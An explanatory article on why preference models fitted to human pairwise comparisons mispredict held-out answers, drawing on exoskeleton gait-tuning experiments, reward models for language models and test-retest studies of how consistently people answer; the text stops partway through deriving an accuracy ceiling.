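# Sources of error in preference models learned from human pairwise comparisons in high-dimensional spaces

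## What is a preference model, and how is it tested?

A preference model is a statistical model that learns from a person's choices between pairs of options and predicts which option they will prefer in new pairs. Engineers use preference models to tune devices that only the wearer can judge, such as powered leg exoskeletons, where one wearer may complete only a few dozen trials. AI developers fit them to thousands or millions of human choices between pairs of texts. The resulting model, called a reward model, scores a language model's outputs, and developers use the scores to train the language model or select its best answers.

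Researchers test a preference model by comparing its predictions with human answers kept out of training. The two often differ. This can happen because the model is wrong, the person answered inconsistently, or the trials left out the part of the space being tested. An invented example will help distinguish these causes. A person is choosing among settings of an office chair with adjustable seat height, backrest angle, lumbar support and armrests.

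### Why people compare instead of scoring

Someone who has no idea what lumbar pressure suits them can still sit in two chairs and pick one. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, give several reasons why asking people to describe their ideal option fails. People often find out what they want only when they see what is possible. A complete description takes more time and effort than they can spare, and even then it would be hard to turn into a numerical function.

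People can instead be asked to score each item out of ten. In principle a score carries more information, since a comparison yields at most one bit. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) tested both methods on seven tasks. For each task, they recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and randomly assigned them to give either numbers or comparisons. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. Direct comparisons had the lower error rate in six tasks. The difference was large for judging the areas of circles (6% for comparisons against 17% for numbers) and small for counting spelling mistakes (40% against 42%). Numbers had a slightly lower error rate for rating advertising tag-lines, but tag-lines have no correct answer, so "error" there meant disagreement between workers. Comparing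 was faster in all seven tasks.

Comparisons also did better than ratings in a study of taste. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways, with five experts to each category of painting. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons (0.795, where 1 means identical rankings) than from ratings on a 1 to 5 scale (0.697). The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. However, the comparisons only put the paintings in order, so the researchers needed the ratings to supply a scale for how good each one was.

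### From utility to probability

A preference model assigns each option an unobserved number, its utility, written f(A) for option A. A perfectly consistent person would always choose the option with the higher utility. Real people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions, so the model predicts a probability. Tucker, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits*, write it in this form:

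P(A preferred to B) = g((f(A) − f(B)) / c)

The link function g turns a difference in utility into a probability. It rises from near 0 to near 1 and equals one half when the utilities are equal. The constant c sets the response noise, the random variation in a person's answers to the same comparison. People nearly always choose the better option when c is small, but choose almost at random when c is large, even if the difference in utility is big.

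The standard choice is the logistic function, g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the older alternative in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He supposed that an option's perceived quality varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution around its usual value, and that a person picks whichever option seems better at that moment. In the simplest case, the fluctuations are independent and all have standard deviation σ, so the difference between two of them has standard deviation √2σ. Then g is the cumulative normal distribution, Φ, and c equals √2σ.

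Suppose that chair setting A has utility 2, setting B has utility 1, and c is 1. The Bradley–Terry model gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, of being chosen. The sitter will choose A roughly 73 times in 100, even though their taste doesn't change. Thurstone's model with c = 1 gives 0.84, but most of that gap comes from the difference in units, and with c = 1.7 it gives 0.72. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

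The logistic and rescaled Gaussian links differ most on pairs where one option is much better than the other. At a utility difference of 5, the chance of choosing the worse option is about 0.7% under the logistic link and 0.16% under the Gaussian one. A single careless answer on such a pair therefore shifts a model with the Gaussian link more. Tucker and colleagues replaced the Gaussian link of earlier exoskeleton work with the logistic one because it performed better in their tests.

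The Bradley–Terry formula also constrains the odds for pairs that nobody has compared. If the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. This rule lets the model predict new comparisons from old ones, but a real person's choices may not follow it.

The formula uses only differences in utility. Adding 10 to every utility changes no prediction, so we cannot tell from pairwise answers whether the sitter likes any of the chairs. Doubling both c and every utility also changes no prediction, so from the answers alone we cannot distinguish a sitter with strong preferences and erratic answers from one with mild preferences and steady answers. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, advise interpreting a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it implies.

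The noise can have more than one source. Thurstone mainly had in mind a single observer whose perception varies. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the same Bradley–Terry formula for annotators with fixed biases, where the randomness comes only from which annotator gets the question. When a dataset pools many people's answers, c reflects both inconsistency within a person and disagreement between people.

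### Two ways to represent utility

A table with one utility per option would be useless for an option that nobody has tried. The model therefore needs a rule for estimating the utility of untried options from information about tried ones.

For devices, a common rule is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth functions. *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Chu and Ghahramani, 2005) describes how to apply it to pairwise answers. Before any trials, every utility has an expected value of zero. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the utilities of two options are correlated. In the paper's simplest example, the correlation falls smoothly as the distance between the options grows. Two seat heights a centimetre apart have nearly the same utility, while the utilities of a very low seat and a very high one are almost independent. An answer about one chair therefore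 also shifts the estimates for similar chairs, but less so as their settings differ more. The exoskeleton model in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) still has this structure, with a Gaussian link.

"Dimension" here means the number of adjustable settings. The chair has four. The exoskeleton of Tucker and colleagues had six: step length, step duration, step width, maximum step height, pelvis roll and pelvis pitch. If each of d settings has m levels, there are m^d combinations, so ten levels per setting give 10,000 combinations for the chair and a million for the exoskeleton.

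Text has no such settings. A reward model starts from a language model already trained to predict text, which converts a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers called features. Developers replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single score. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the features. "Dimension" here means the length of the list. Liu and colleagues give this length as 768 for the small version of GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Engineers did not choose these features individually, and a single feature seldom has a plain meaning. The number of features therefore can't be compared directly with the number of dials, and it doesn't show that text is two thousand times harder than walking.

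Preference models rely on features because each response is compared so few times. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public ranking of 130 chatbots based on more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. That is too few to estimate a separate utility for each response, so the model has to use the features to generalize from one response to another.

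### Training

Reward models usually learn by maximum likelihood, which means fitting the utility function that makes people's actual answers most probable. Each answer contributes a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. If the model gives chair A a probability of 0.73 and the sitter chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the sitter chooses B, it is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. When the score is a weighted sum of features, this amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two feature lists. The result is a single function, with no indication of how reliable it is in any particular region.

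Gaussian-process models learn by Bayesian updating. The prior distribution over utility functions, multiplied by the probability of each observed answer, gives a posterior distribution: the utility functions that remain plausible, weighted by how plausible they are. The exact posterior is awkward to compute, so Chu and Ghahramani approximate it with a normal distribution centred on its peak. For a new pair, their prediction is

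P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / s), where s² = 2σ² + Var(f(A) − f(B))

Here μ_A and μ_B are the estimated utilities, 2σ² is the response noise, and the variance term is the model's remaining uncertainty about the difference between the two utilities. Suppose the estimated difference and the noise term are both 1. If the utilities are known exactly, the variance term is 0 and the predicted probability is 0.84. If the variance term is 3, the probability drops to 0.69. Inconsistent answers from the sitter and a lack of data about the two chairs both push the prediction towards one half, so the probability alone can't be used to tell them apart.

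### Testing on held-out comparisons

A held-out comparison is a human answer that researchers keep out of training and use to test the model. Held-out accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the model gives the higher probability to the option the person chose. If the model matches the person's choice on 72 of 100 held-out pairs, its accuracy is 72%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

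Accuracy treats a prediction of 0.51 and one of 0.99 alike. Calibration is a separate check of whether the probabilities are right. Of all the pairs on which the model gives one option a 70% chance, people should choose that option in about 70%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends both checks for reward models, and also recommends examining how systems trained on the scores behave. Sun and colleagues put less weight on the probabilities, because a developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses needs the order to be right, and any rescaling that keeps the order will do.

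A model's score on held-out pairs has two limitations. First, if those pairs involve the same few chairs as the training trials, a high score is weak evidence that the model can predict preferences about chairs the sitter has never tried. Second, each held-out answer is usually a single response from a person who might have answered differently. If the sitter has a 0.73 probability of choosing one chair over another, even a model that gives exactly that probability will mispredict about 27 in 100 such choices, so held-out accuracy has a ceiling below 100%.

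### Why a prediction can be wrong

A mismatch between the model and a held-out answer can have four causes, and several may act at once.

- Noise in the training answers: the sitter usually prefers the higher seat but was distracted in the one trial that compared the two heights and chose the lower, so the model learned the wrong order.
- Noise in the held-out answers: the model correctly predicts that the sitter prefers an upright backrest, but on the day of the test the sitter is tired and picks the reclined one.
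- Poor coverage: every training trial used seats between 42 and 48 centimetres high, and the held-out pair includes one at 55.
- Misspecification, a mismatch between the form of the model and the way people choose: the sitter prefers A to B for its back support, B to C for its seat height and C to A for its armrests, a circle that no single set of utilities can reproduce.

Some forms of misspecification have known fixes. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) covers models for people with several conflicting utilities and for people who cannot tell close options apart.

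Held-out accuracy counts errors from all four causes as misses, but further trials can reduce only two of the causes. Repeating a comparison averages out noise in the training answers, and trying new settings improves coverage. Neither makes the sitter's held-out answers more consistent or corrects misspecification. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that when people's choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry form, training approaches the closest approximation that the form allows, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. A sitter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would therefore leave the model with a compromise that depends on the selection of trials.

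## What do the exoskeleton gait experiments show?

A group based mainly at the California Institute of Technology published three studies of walking preferences in 2019 and 2020. In the last two, some predictions were wrong, and either noisy answers or sparse coverage could have caused the errors. The researchers could not tell from the experiments how much each had contributed.

All three studies used Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton made by Wandercraft. Its 12 motorized joints move the wearer's legs, so people with paralysed legs can use it. Engineers often tune other exoskeletons by measuring how much energy the wearer burns, but an Atalante wearer doesn't need to put in any effort, so energy use is a poor measure of comfort. The researchers had computed a library of stable gaits in advance, and they asked for preferences to find out which ones a particular wearer liked.

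### Searching for the best gait

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) first tested a single setting, step length. Three able-bodied people each completed 20 trials. For each trial, the CoSpar algorithm picked one of 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After each trial the wearer compared the gait only with the previous one, because people had trouble remembering more than two. Wearers could also ask for a longer or shorter step, and CoSpar then recorded the requested gait as preferred to the one they had just walked.

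Afterwards the wearers tried three gaits, with high, medium and low estimated utility, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three wearers' rankings matched the model's. One wearer repeated the experiment with pairs of settings and gave two more rankings, which also matched. A random ranking would match one time in six, but the researchers made the test fairly easy by picking gaits with very different estimated utilities.

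CoSpar recalculates the utility of every possible gait after every trial. With six settings and a million possible gaits, that takes far too long while someone stands waiting in an exoskeleton. In 2020, Tucker and colleagues got round this with a method called LineCoSpar, which repeats four steps:

1. Draw a line in a random direction through the gait that currently has the highest estimated utility, and mark evenly spaced gaits along it.
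2. Update the estimates for the gaits on the line and for every gait the wearer has already tried or suggested.
3. Draw one utility function at random from those that remain plausible, and have the wearer walk the gait that scores highest under it.
4. Ask the wearer to compare this gait with the previous one and, if they wish, to suggest a change.

On the office chair, one such line might raise the seat and recline the backrest together. The random draw in step 3 leads the search to try uncertain gaits as well as ones that already look good, because an uncertain gait will sometimes get the highest score in the draw. If each line has ten points, the model never has to update more than 68 gaits in the first 30 trials. This saves computing time, but the model still has to infer the wearer's preferences among a million gaits from a few answers.

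Six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton tested LineCoSpar for about an hour each. Each person completed 30 trials, which gave at most 29 pairwise preferences, since the first gait had no earlier one to compare with and "no preference" answers added no data. They could also make up to 30 suggestions each. A suggestion extends the data to gaits the wearer hasn't tried, but someone who asks for a longer step may dislike it once they try it.

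The researchers then ran a validation round without telling the wearers that it had begun. Each wearer compared the model's top-ranked gait with four randomly chosen gaits. The six wearers preferred the top-ranked gait in 3, 4, 4, 1, 4 and 4 of their four comparisons, or 20 of 24 overall (83%).

The validation round tested only the gait the model predicted to be best. Wearers did not compare two middling gaits, so the round did not test how the model ordered the rest of the space. The result also does not show that the model had found the wearer's true favourite. If a wearer answered with perfect consistency, a gait better than 83% of the alternatives would win 83% of its comparisons with random ones. The result is therefore consistent with a search that finds good gaits, but not necessarily the best.

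For the fourth person, the model predicted only one of the four validation answers correctly. This could be due to noise: some inconsistent answers during training could have given the wrong gait the highest estimate, or the wearer might have answered the validation questions differently on another day. Four answers are also too few to rule out chance. Poor coverage is another possible cause. Splitting each of the six settings into just "low" and "high" gives 64 combinations, more than twice the number of trials, so this person's favourite gaits may have been unlike any they tried.

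Noise in the wearer's answers can also cause poor coverage, because each new line in the search passes through the gait that currently looks best. If a mistaken answer in the third trial makes a poor gait look best, the next line will pass through it, and the wearer may spend several trials in the wrong part of the space before later answers correct the estimate. A researcher would then see sparse coverage near the good gaits in the finished dataset, even though the problem began with one mistaken answer.

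Tucker and colleagues also built a formula from physical measures of balance and movement and fitted it to the other five people's answers. It agreed with 75% of the fourth person's answers, compared with about 50% expected if that person had been guessing. This might mean the fourth person's preferences were orderly and the personal model had missed them. But the evidence is weak, because there were very few answers and the same method did badly for the fifth person. When fitted to everyone else's answers, the formula agreed with only 12.5% of the fifth person's. A formula favouring a more static kind of balance matched all of them.

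### Mapping the whole region

LineCoSpar concentrates its trials where the wearer seems most comfortable, so its estimates elsewhere are imprecise. In *ROIAL*, Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020) tried to map preferences across the whole region to understand why people like some gaits and dislike others. Their maps suggested, for example, that all three wearers strongly disliked gaits with the least pelvis roll and pitch. A search that stays near each person's favourite gait would probably miss this.

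The experiments varied four gait settings, with ten levels of step length, seven of step duration, and five each of pelvis roll and pelvis pitch, giving 1,750 possible gaits. Three people without disabilities completed 30 training trials and 10 validation trials. After each trial, the wearer labelled the gait "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good", and could also say whether they preferred it to the previous gait. A choice among four labels carries up to two bits of information, twice the maximum for a comparison. Comparisons still help because two gaits with the same label may differ a good deal in comfort.

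Mapping the whole space has an obvious drawback, which is that people have to walk in gaits they hate. "Very bad" meant that the wearer felt so unsafe or uncomfortable that they never wanted to repeat the gait. ROIAL, short for Region of Interest Active Learning, estimates where these gaits lie and tries to avoid them. It keeps a gait as a candidate only if

estimated utility + λ × standard deviation > b

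Here b is the boundary between "very bad" and "bad", and the standard deviation measures the model's uncertainty about that gait. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.45 for the human trials. Suppose b is 1 and a gait has an estimated utility of 0.8. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the total is 1.07 and the gait remains a candidate. If trials of similar gaits reduce the standard deviation to 0.3 without changing the estimate, the total falls to 0.935 and ROIAL stops offering the gait. A positive λ can keep a gait with a low estimate as a candidate when the model is uncertain about it, so wearers occasionally walk with a bad gait. The researchers accepted this because a bad gait here is unpleasant but not catastrophic.

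For each trial, ROIAL took 500 gaits at random, removed those that failed this test, and chose the remaining gait for which the user's answer was expected to give the most information about the utilities.

Li and colleagues used a different validation method from LineCoSpar's. They chose 10 gaits that the wearer hadn't tried in training, including at least two predicted to be bad, two neutral and two good, and left out any predicted to be very bad. They then compared each gait's predicted category with the wearer's label. Most predictions were within one category of the label.

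Being within one category is a lenient standard on a four-point scale, because predicting "neutral" every time would meet it unless the wearer answered "very bad". The check also doesn't measure how well the model predicts pairwise choices. The model could put two gaits in the right category but order them wrongly, or order them correctly while rating both one category too high.

### Why the errors could not be divided up

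Li and colleagues expected more trials to improve the predictions. Each wearer had tried less than 2% of the gaits in training, and in simulations the predictions had improved as the number of trials rose from 80 to 240. But they named the high noise in the category labels as a limitation, and suggested that it might depend on a wearer's experience and the order of the gaits. They had expected labels to be noisier than comparisons, because a wearer has to remember every earlier gait to label consistently, while a comparison involves only two.

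Both explanations are plausible, but the validation trials can't show how much each contributed. Suppose the model predicts "good" for a new gait and the wearer says "bad". The researchers would record the same error whether the wearer had never tried anything similar, had mislabelled a similar gait in training, or would have said "good" on most other days.

The researchers could have measured the label noise most directly by having wearers repeat a gait without knowing it and checking whether the label changed. However, they deliberately excluded every training gait from the validation round, which was sensible for testing predictions about new gaits but removed this opportunity.

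Li and colleagues fixed the model's noise constants before the experiment, noting that estimating them during learning was possible but could require a great deal of computing. The model's estimates therefore depended on an assumption about how consistent the wearers were, and the fitted model couldn't be used to measure that consistency.

Simulations don't show how noisy the exoskeleton users' answers were either, because researchers know the true utilities and choose the noise themselves. ROIAL learned more slowly when Li and colleagues made the simulated answers noisier, so the same error rate could result from a few trials with consistent answers or many trials with erratic ones. Tucker and colleagues ran a similar test on a standard six-dimensional function and found that LineCoSpar tolerated moderate noise.

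The figure of 2% is also weaker evidence of poor coverage than it looks, because the share of gaits tried doesn't show how sharply comfort changes with the settings. If comfort changes gradually, 30 well-spread gaits could provide information about most of the 1,750. But if a slight change in pelvis pitch can turn a good gait into a bad one, several hundred might not be enough.

### What later studies tested

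One way to cope with having few trials is to use data from other people. In *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons*, Lee, Shetty and colleagues (2023) tuned four settings of a powered ankle exoskeleton: the peak torque, its timing, and how the assistance builds up and dies away. They trained a neural network on data from earlier users. For each new wearer, an evolutionary algorithm generated variations on profiles that earlier users had liked, and the network ranked them. The wearer then chose between a new profile and their previous choice. According to the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station*, most wearers were repeatedly choosing the same profile by the 45th of their 50 choices.

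The researchers then paired each person's final profile with 10 random ones. Wearers preferred the final profile 88% of the time on average, after fewer than 50 queries by Lee and colleagues' count. Like the LineCoSpar result, this tests the best setting. It shows that borrowed data can help find a good profile quickly, but not how well the network orders the profiles that a wearer likes less. Borrowing data is also another possible source of error, since a new wearer's tastes may differ from those of the people who supplied it.

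In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) used only 12 comparisons per person. Eight people tested a hip exoskeleton with six settings, which controlled the peak torque, peak time and rise time of the assistance in each direction of leg movement. For each comparison, they walked for 20 seconds with one assistance profile, 5 seconds without assistance and 20 seconds with the other profile.

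The method could work with so few answers because it assumed that utility is a weighted sum of the six settings, which leaves only six weights to learn. But a weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily as a setting increases, so it cannot represent a wearer who prefers medium torque to both extremes. This assumption is a possible source of misspecification, and Ramella and colleagues list it as a limitation.

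In the validation round, the researchers compared each wearer's preferred profile with altered versions of it, changing the peak torques by 2 newton-metres and the timings by 7% of the gait cycle. Most people kept choosing the original, but validation failed for four of the eight when the rise times changed. The researchers suggest that people are less sensitive to rise time once the peak torque and its timing suit them.

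The change in rise time was 70% of the range used in the experiment. If the researchers are right, these four people barely cared about rise time and their answers were close to guesses. Alternatively, the model may still have had the wrong rise time after 12 comparisons. Repeating the comparison would help distinguish these explanations. An indifferent wearer would choose each version about half the time, while a wearer whose preference the model had estimated wrongly would keep choosing the altered one.

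*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, the most recent hip study to report a validation accuracy, gives 90.7% for six settings after 20 rounds of comparison. Its search favours candidates in regions with high estimated utility. Like LineCoSpar, it efficiently finds a setting the wearer likes but leaves few trials for learning about the rest of the space.

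*Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) came closer to testing the whole map. In its ankle experiment, six people tried 101 of 775 combinations of peak torque and timing at each of three walking speeds, and gave 100 pairwise answers per speed. The researchers fitted models to short runs of 2 to 20 trials and used them to predict comparisons outside the run. In an elbow experiment with three settings, people lifted different weights, sometimes after tiring exercise.

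The models' predictions were only modestly accurate after very short runs. Wearers could choose either option or call a tie, so guessing evenly would give each answer a probability of 0.33. After five trials per speed, the ankle model's average loss was equivalent to giving the wearer's actual answer a probability of about 0.44. For the elbow model, the equivalent probability was about 0.37, barely better than guessing.

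These models shared information between similar conditions, so an answer at one walking speed also shifted the estimates at nearby speeds. Baek and colleagues compared them with models that learned each condition separately. After five trials, sharing had reduced the average loss by 0.040 for the ankle and 0.013 for the elbow. They tested both kinds of model on the same held-out answers, so noise in those answers can't explain the difference. At least this part of the error came from too little information about the wearer's preferences in each condition. The remaining error could be due to noise, further gaps in the data or the form of the model.

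Sharing data across conditions helps only if preferences are similar across them. For most participants, preferences differed more between distant conditions than between nearby ones. A model that pools all the data and ignores walking speed would treat some of these real differences as inconsistency.

The experiment still could not measure response noise. If a wearer preferred a setting that they had placed in a lower category, the experimenters asked them to repeat the latest category rating and comparison until the two agreed, and analysed only the final answers. This gives the model more consistent data but removes some of the contradictions that would have shown how noisy people's first answers were. In the elbow experiment, people tried one profile at both the start and the end of each condition, but the researchers included the repeat to balance the comparisons and used the same fixed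 noise constant for everyone.

People who search for their own preferred settings also leave many untried. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, gave 11 people a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton until they were satisfied. Participants tried a median of 30.5 settings, about as many as in the LineCoSpar trials. They nearly always changed one timing at a time, and on average each explored about half the range that the group covered. They may have stopped at a comfortable setting without finding one they would have liked more.

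There is some evidence that people can find a preferred setting again. In an earlier ankle study described by the University of Michigan (2022), wearers adjusted torque and timing by touching a blank grid, so they had to rely on how the assistance felt. Schäfer and colleagues cite that study as evidence that people can reliably identify the profile they prefer, at least when they have only two settings to adjust.

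## How much disagreement comes from inconsistent human answers?

The exoskeleton researchers could not say how many prediction errors came from noise, because they had not measured how consistently the wearers answered. A test–retest study measures consistency directly by asking people to judge the same pairs again later, without seeing their earlier choices, and counting how often their two answers match. This consistency also limits how accurately any preference model can predict held-out answers. Few researchers measure it, though. *Rating Roulette* (2025) notes that studies comparing automatic judges with human ones often don't check whether either kind of judge answers consistently.

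### How often people repeat their answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) retested ten people who had compared pairs of chatbot replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not. They could call either reply "much better" or "slightly better", or answer "about the same". Three days after the first comparisons, they judged 75 pairs again and preferred the same reply in 51 (68.0%).

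When the ten participants had first called a reply "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%). When they had called it "slightly better", they did so in 17 of 29 (58.6%), not far above the 50% expected from random choice. The Bradley–Terry model predicts a gap like this, since a small difference in utility gives a choice probability near one half. But the study was small, and sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 57% to 78% around the overall figure of 68%. The true uncertainty is probably greater because the same ten people gave all the answers.

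El Husaini, Maberry and Martin (2023), in *Validation of a modified visual analogue scale to measure user-perceived comfort*, found even less consistency in the answers of 14 people who had never used an exoskeleton. Each person walked in powered ankle exoskeletons with about ten combinations of two control settings, for three minutes each, then repeated the sequence. After every walk they marked their comfort on a 100-millimetre line that showed their previous mark. The researchers used the marks to rank each combination as more comfortable than the one before it, less comfortable or no different. These rankings matched between the two rounds in 48% of cases.

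That figure includes "no change" answers, so it isn't comparable with the 68% for chatbot replies. Given how often these wearers used each of the three possible answers, their answers would match by chance about 33% of the time. Excluding every case with a "no change" answer in either round leaves 65, of which 39 match (60%, against 50% by chance).

The wearers' marks on the line were just as inconsistent. El Husaini and colleagues calculated a repeatability coefficient of 39 millimetres, which is roughly twice the standard deviation of the gap between a person's two marks for the same setting. The coefficient is typically 12 to 20 millimetres in pain surveys. The median wearer used only 40 millimetres of the line in the whole experiment, so the noise was about as large as the differences the marks were supposed to measure.

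Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), in *The role of user preference in the customized control of robotic exoskeletons*, reached a much more favourable result when wearers tuned an ankle exoskeleton on a blank grid. Each of the 24 participants searched for their favourite torque and timing several times. The standard deviation of each person's chosen settings averaged 1.7 newton-metres for torque and 1.5% of the gait cycle for timing. The variation in torque within a person was small compared with the range across the group, which ran from 7.9 to 19.4 newton-metres. Timing was less clear-cut because preferences across the group ranged only from 54.1% to 59.2% of the gait cycle.

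The tasks differed in ways that could explain much of the gap. People tuning their own exoskeleton could jump between very different settings within seconds, and they settled on a favourite in 105 seconds on average. Wearers in the comfort study had to walk for three minutes before answering, and some reported that they noticed a change at first but could no longer feel it by the end of the trial. Comfort-study wearers also had to judge settings across the range, including ones they may have found about equally good. Someone can reliably choose the same favourite setting and still give inconsistent answers when comparing two mediocre ones.

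For the same reason, we can't convert Ingraham and colleagues' standard deviation of 1.7 newton-metres into a test–retest agreement. How often a person would choose 10 over 14 newton-metres depends on how quickly their comfort drops as the setting moves away from their favourite. El Husaini and colleagues also asked about comfort, which may be only part of why people prefer a setting.

In both studies, tastes seem to have changed during the experiment. Ingraham and colleagues found that first-time users wanted more torque as they gained experience. In the comfort study, 11 of the 14 wearers had a substantially different map of comfortable settings in the second round, and for six of them the most comfortable area moved towards moderate settings. A wearer whose taste has changed will contradict their earlier answers even if their answers on any given day are consistent.

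The largest of these studies, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The participants attended three to five sessions and answered 60 questions in each. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, so each person answered each of them six to ten times. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were more consistent when nearly every fact favoured the same patient than when the facts conflicted.

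These figures slightly overstate how consistent people are, because the researchers worked out each person's usual answer from the same few responses they used to measure consistency. Someone who answered six times by flipping a coin would appear to give their "usual" answer 66% of the time on average.

Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes in people's answers were not just random noise, because they were more common when a question was difficult, when a person weighed many factors and when the person took longer to answer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, because random noise also changes more answers when two options are close in utility. Their evidence for real changes of mind is somewhat better. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and found that the models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation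 was only −0.12.

Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. Bradley–Terry neural networks trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable in both their repeated answers and their session-by-session models than for people who were stable in both. Noise in the training and test answers could explain this, but the unstable people also tended to weigh more factors, so their preferences may have been harder to learn from a few hundred answers.

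### Preferences that may not exist

The discussion so far has assumed that people have a preference and sometimes fail to report it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a language model on the scores of a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether people's answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

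A person with no preference may still answer because the task requires it. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. The political scientist Philip Converse described these in 1964, after finding that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Someone judging the office chair would probably give a non-attitude if asked to choose between two slightly different greys for the underside of the seat.

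Constructed preferences are put together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Someone comparing a firm seat with a soft one might think about posture in the morning but comfort in the evening, and so choose differently. The answers still contain information about what the person cares about, but they depend on the circumstances. For Ghafouri and colleagues, a genuine preference is stable over time and across equivalent wordings, fits with the person's related attitudes and predicts what they do.

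Researchers searched PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, and found 44 cases in which the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as constructed preferences. Four more looked like mistakes, such as not reading the reply, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

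The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% doesn't estimate how many answers in RLHF are non-attitudes. The classification also relied on their judgement. One criterion was whether they could think of any reasonable preference someone might have about the content, so a greeting was likely to count as a non-attitude almost by definition. A changed score also doesn't always mean a changed preference. The person who scored the greeting 50 and then 100 may have been using the scale differently, and might have preferred the greeting to a rude reply both times.

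Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency changes a group's verdict. They used PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Removing the more inconsistent people flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Purely random errors would tend to cancel out, so the researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But severe raters may look consistent because of the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent people would produce a better reward model.

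Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these inconsistencies aren't simply due to inattention, because they persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of the question. They also consider whether a better noise model could handle the problem. They agree that if someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it is often reasonable to call this a weak preference. But they worry that a noise model treats someone with no preference the same as someone whose answer depends on context.

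The distinction between constructed preferences and non-attitudes doesn't affect measured accuracy on a single pair. If a person is equally likely to choose either option, nobody can predict their answer better than chance, whatever the reason. The distinction does affect what developers can do about the errors. More information about the context might make a constructed preference predictable, but it won't help with a non-attitude because there is no preference to learn.

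Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, offers another kind of evidence that people hold some preferences only loosely. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot replies and then explained their choice. In four trials each, the explanation page showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. They failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps, and many justified a choice they hadn't made.

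The result fits the idea of constructed preferences, but it doesn't measure inconsistency. People read unfamiliar texts and could no longer see the two replies side by side, so they may have forgotten which was which. Some people who hadn't reported the swap even gave explanations that matched their original choice. Wu would have had to show people the pairs again to find out whether they would choose differently.

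### The accuracy ceiling

Test–retest agreement can be used to estimate the accuracy ceiling, which is the held-out accuracy of a model that knows every true choice probability. Suppose a person chooses the first option in a pair with probability p, and their answers on two days are independent. They choose the first option both times with probability p², and the second option both times with probability (1 − p)². Averaging over all the pairs, written E, gives

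Agreement = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

An ideal model always predicts the more likely answer, so

Ceiling = E[max(p, 1 − p)]

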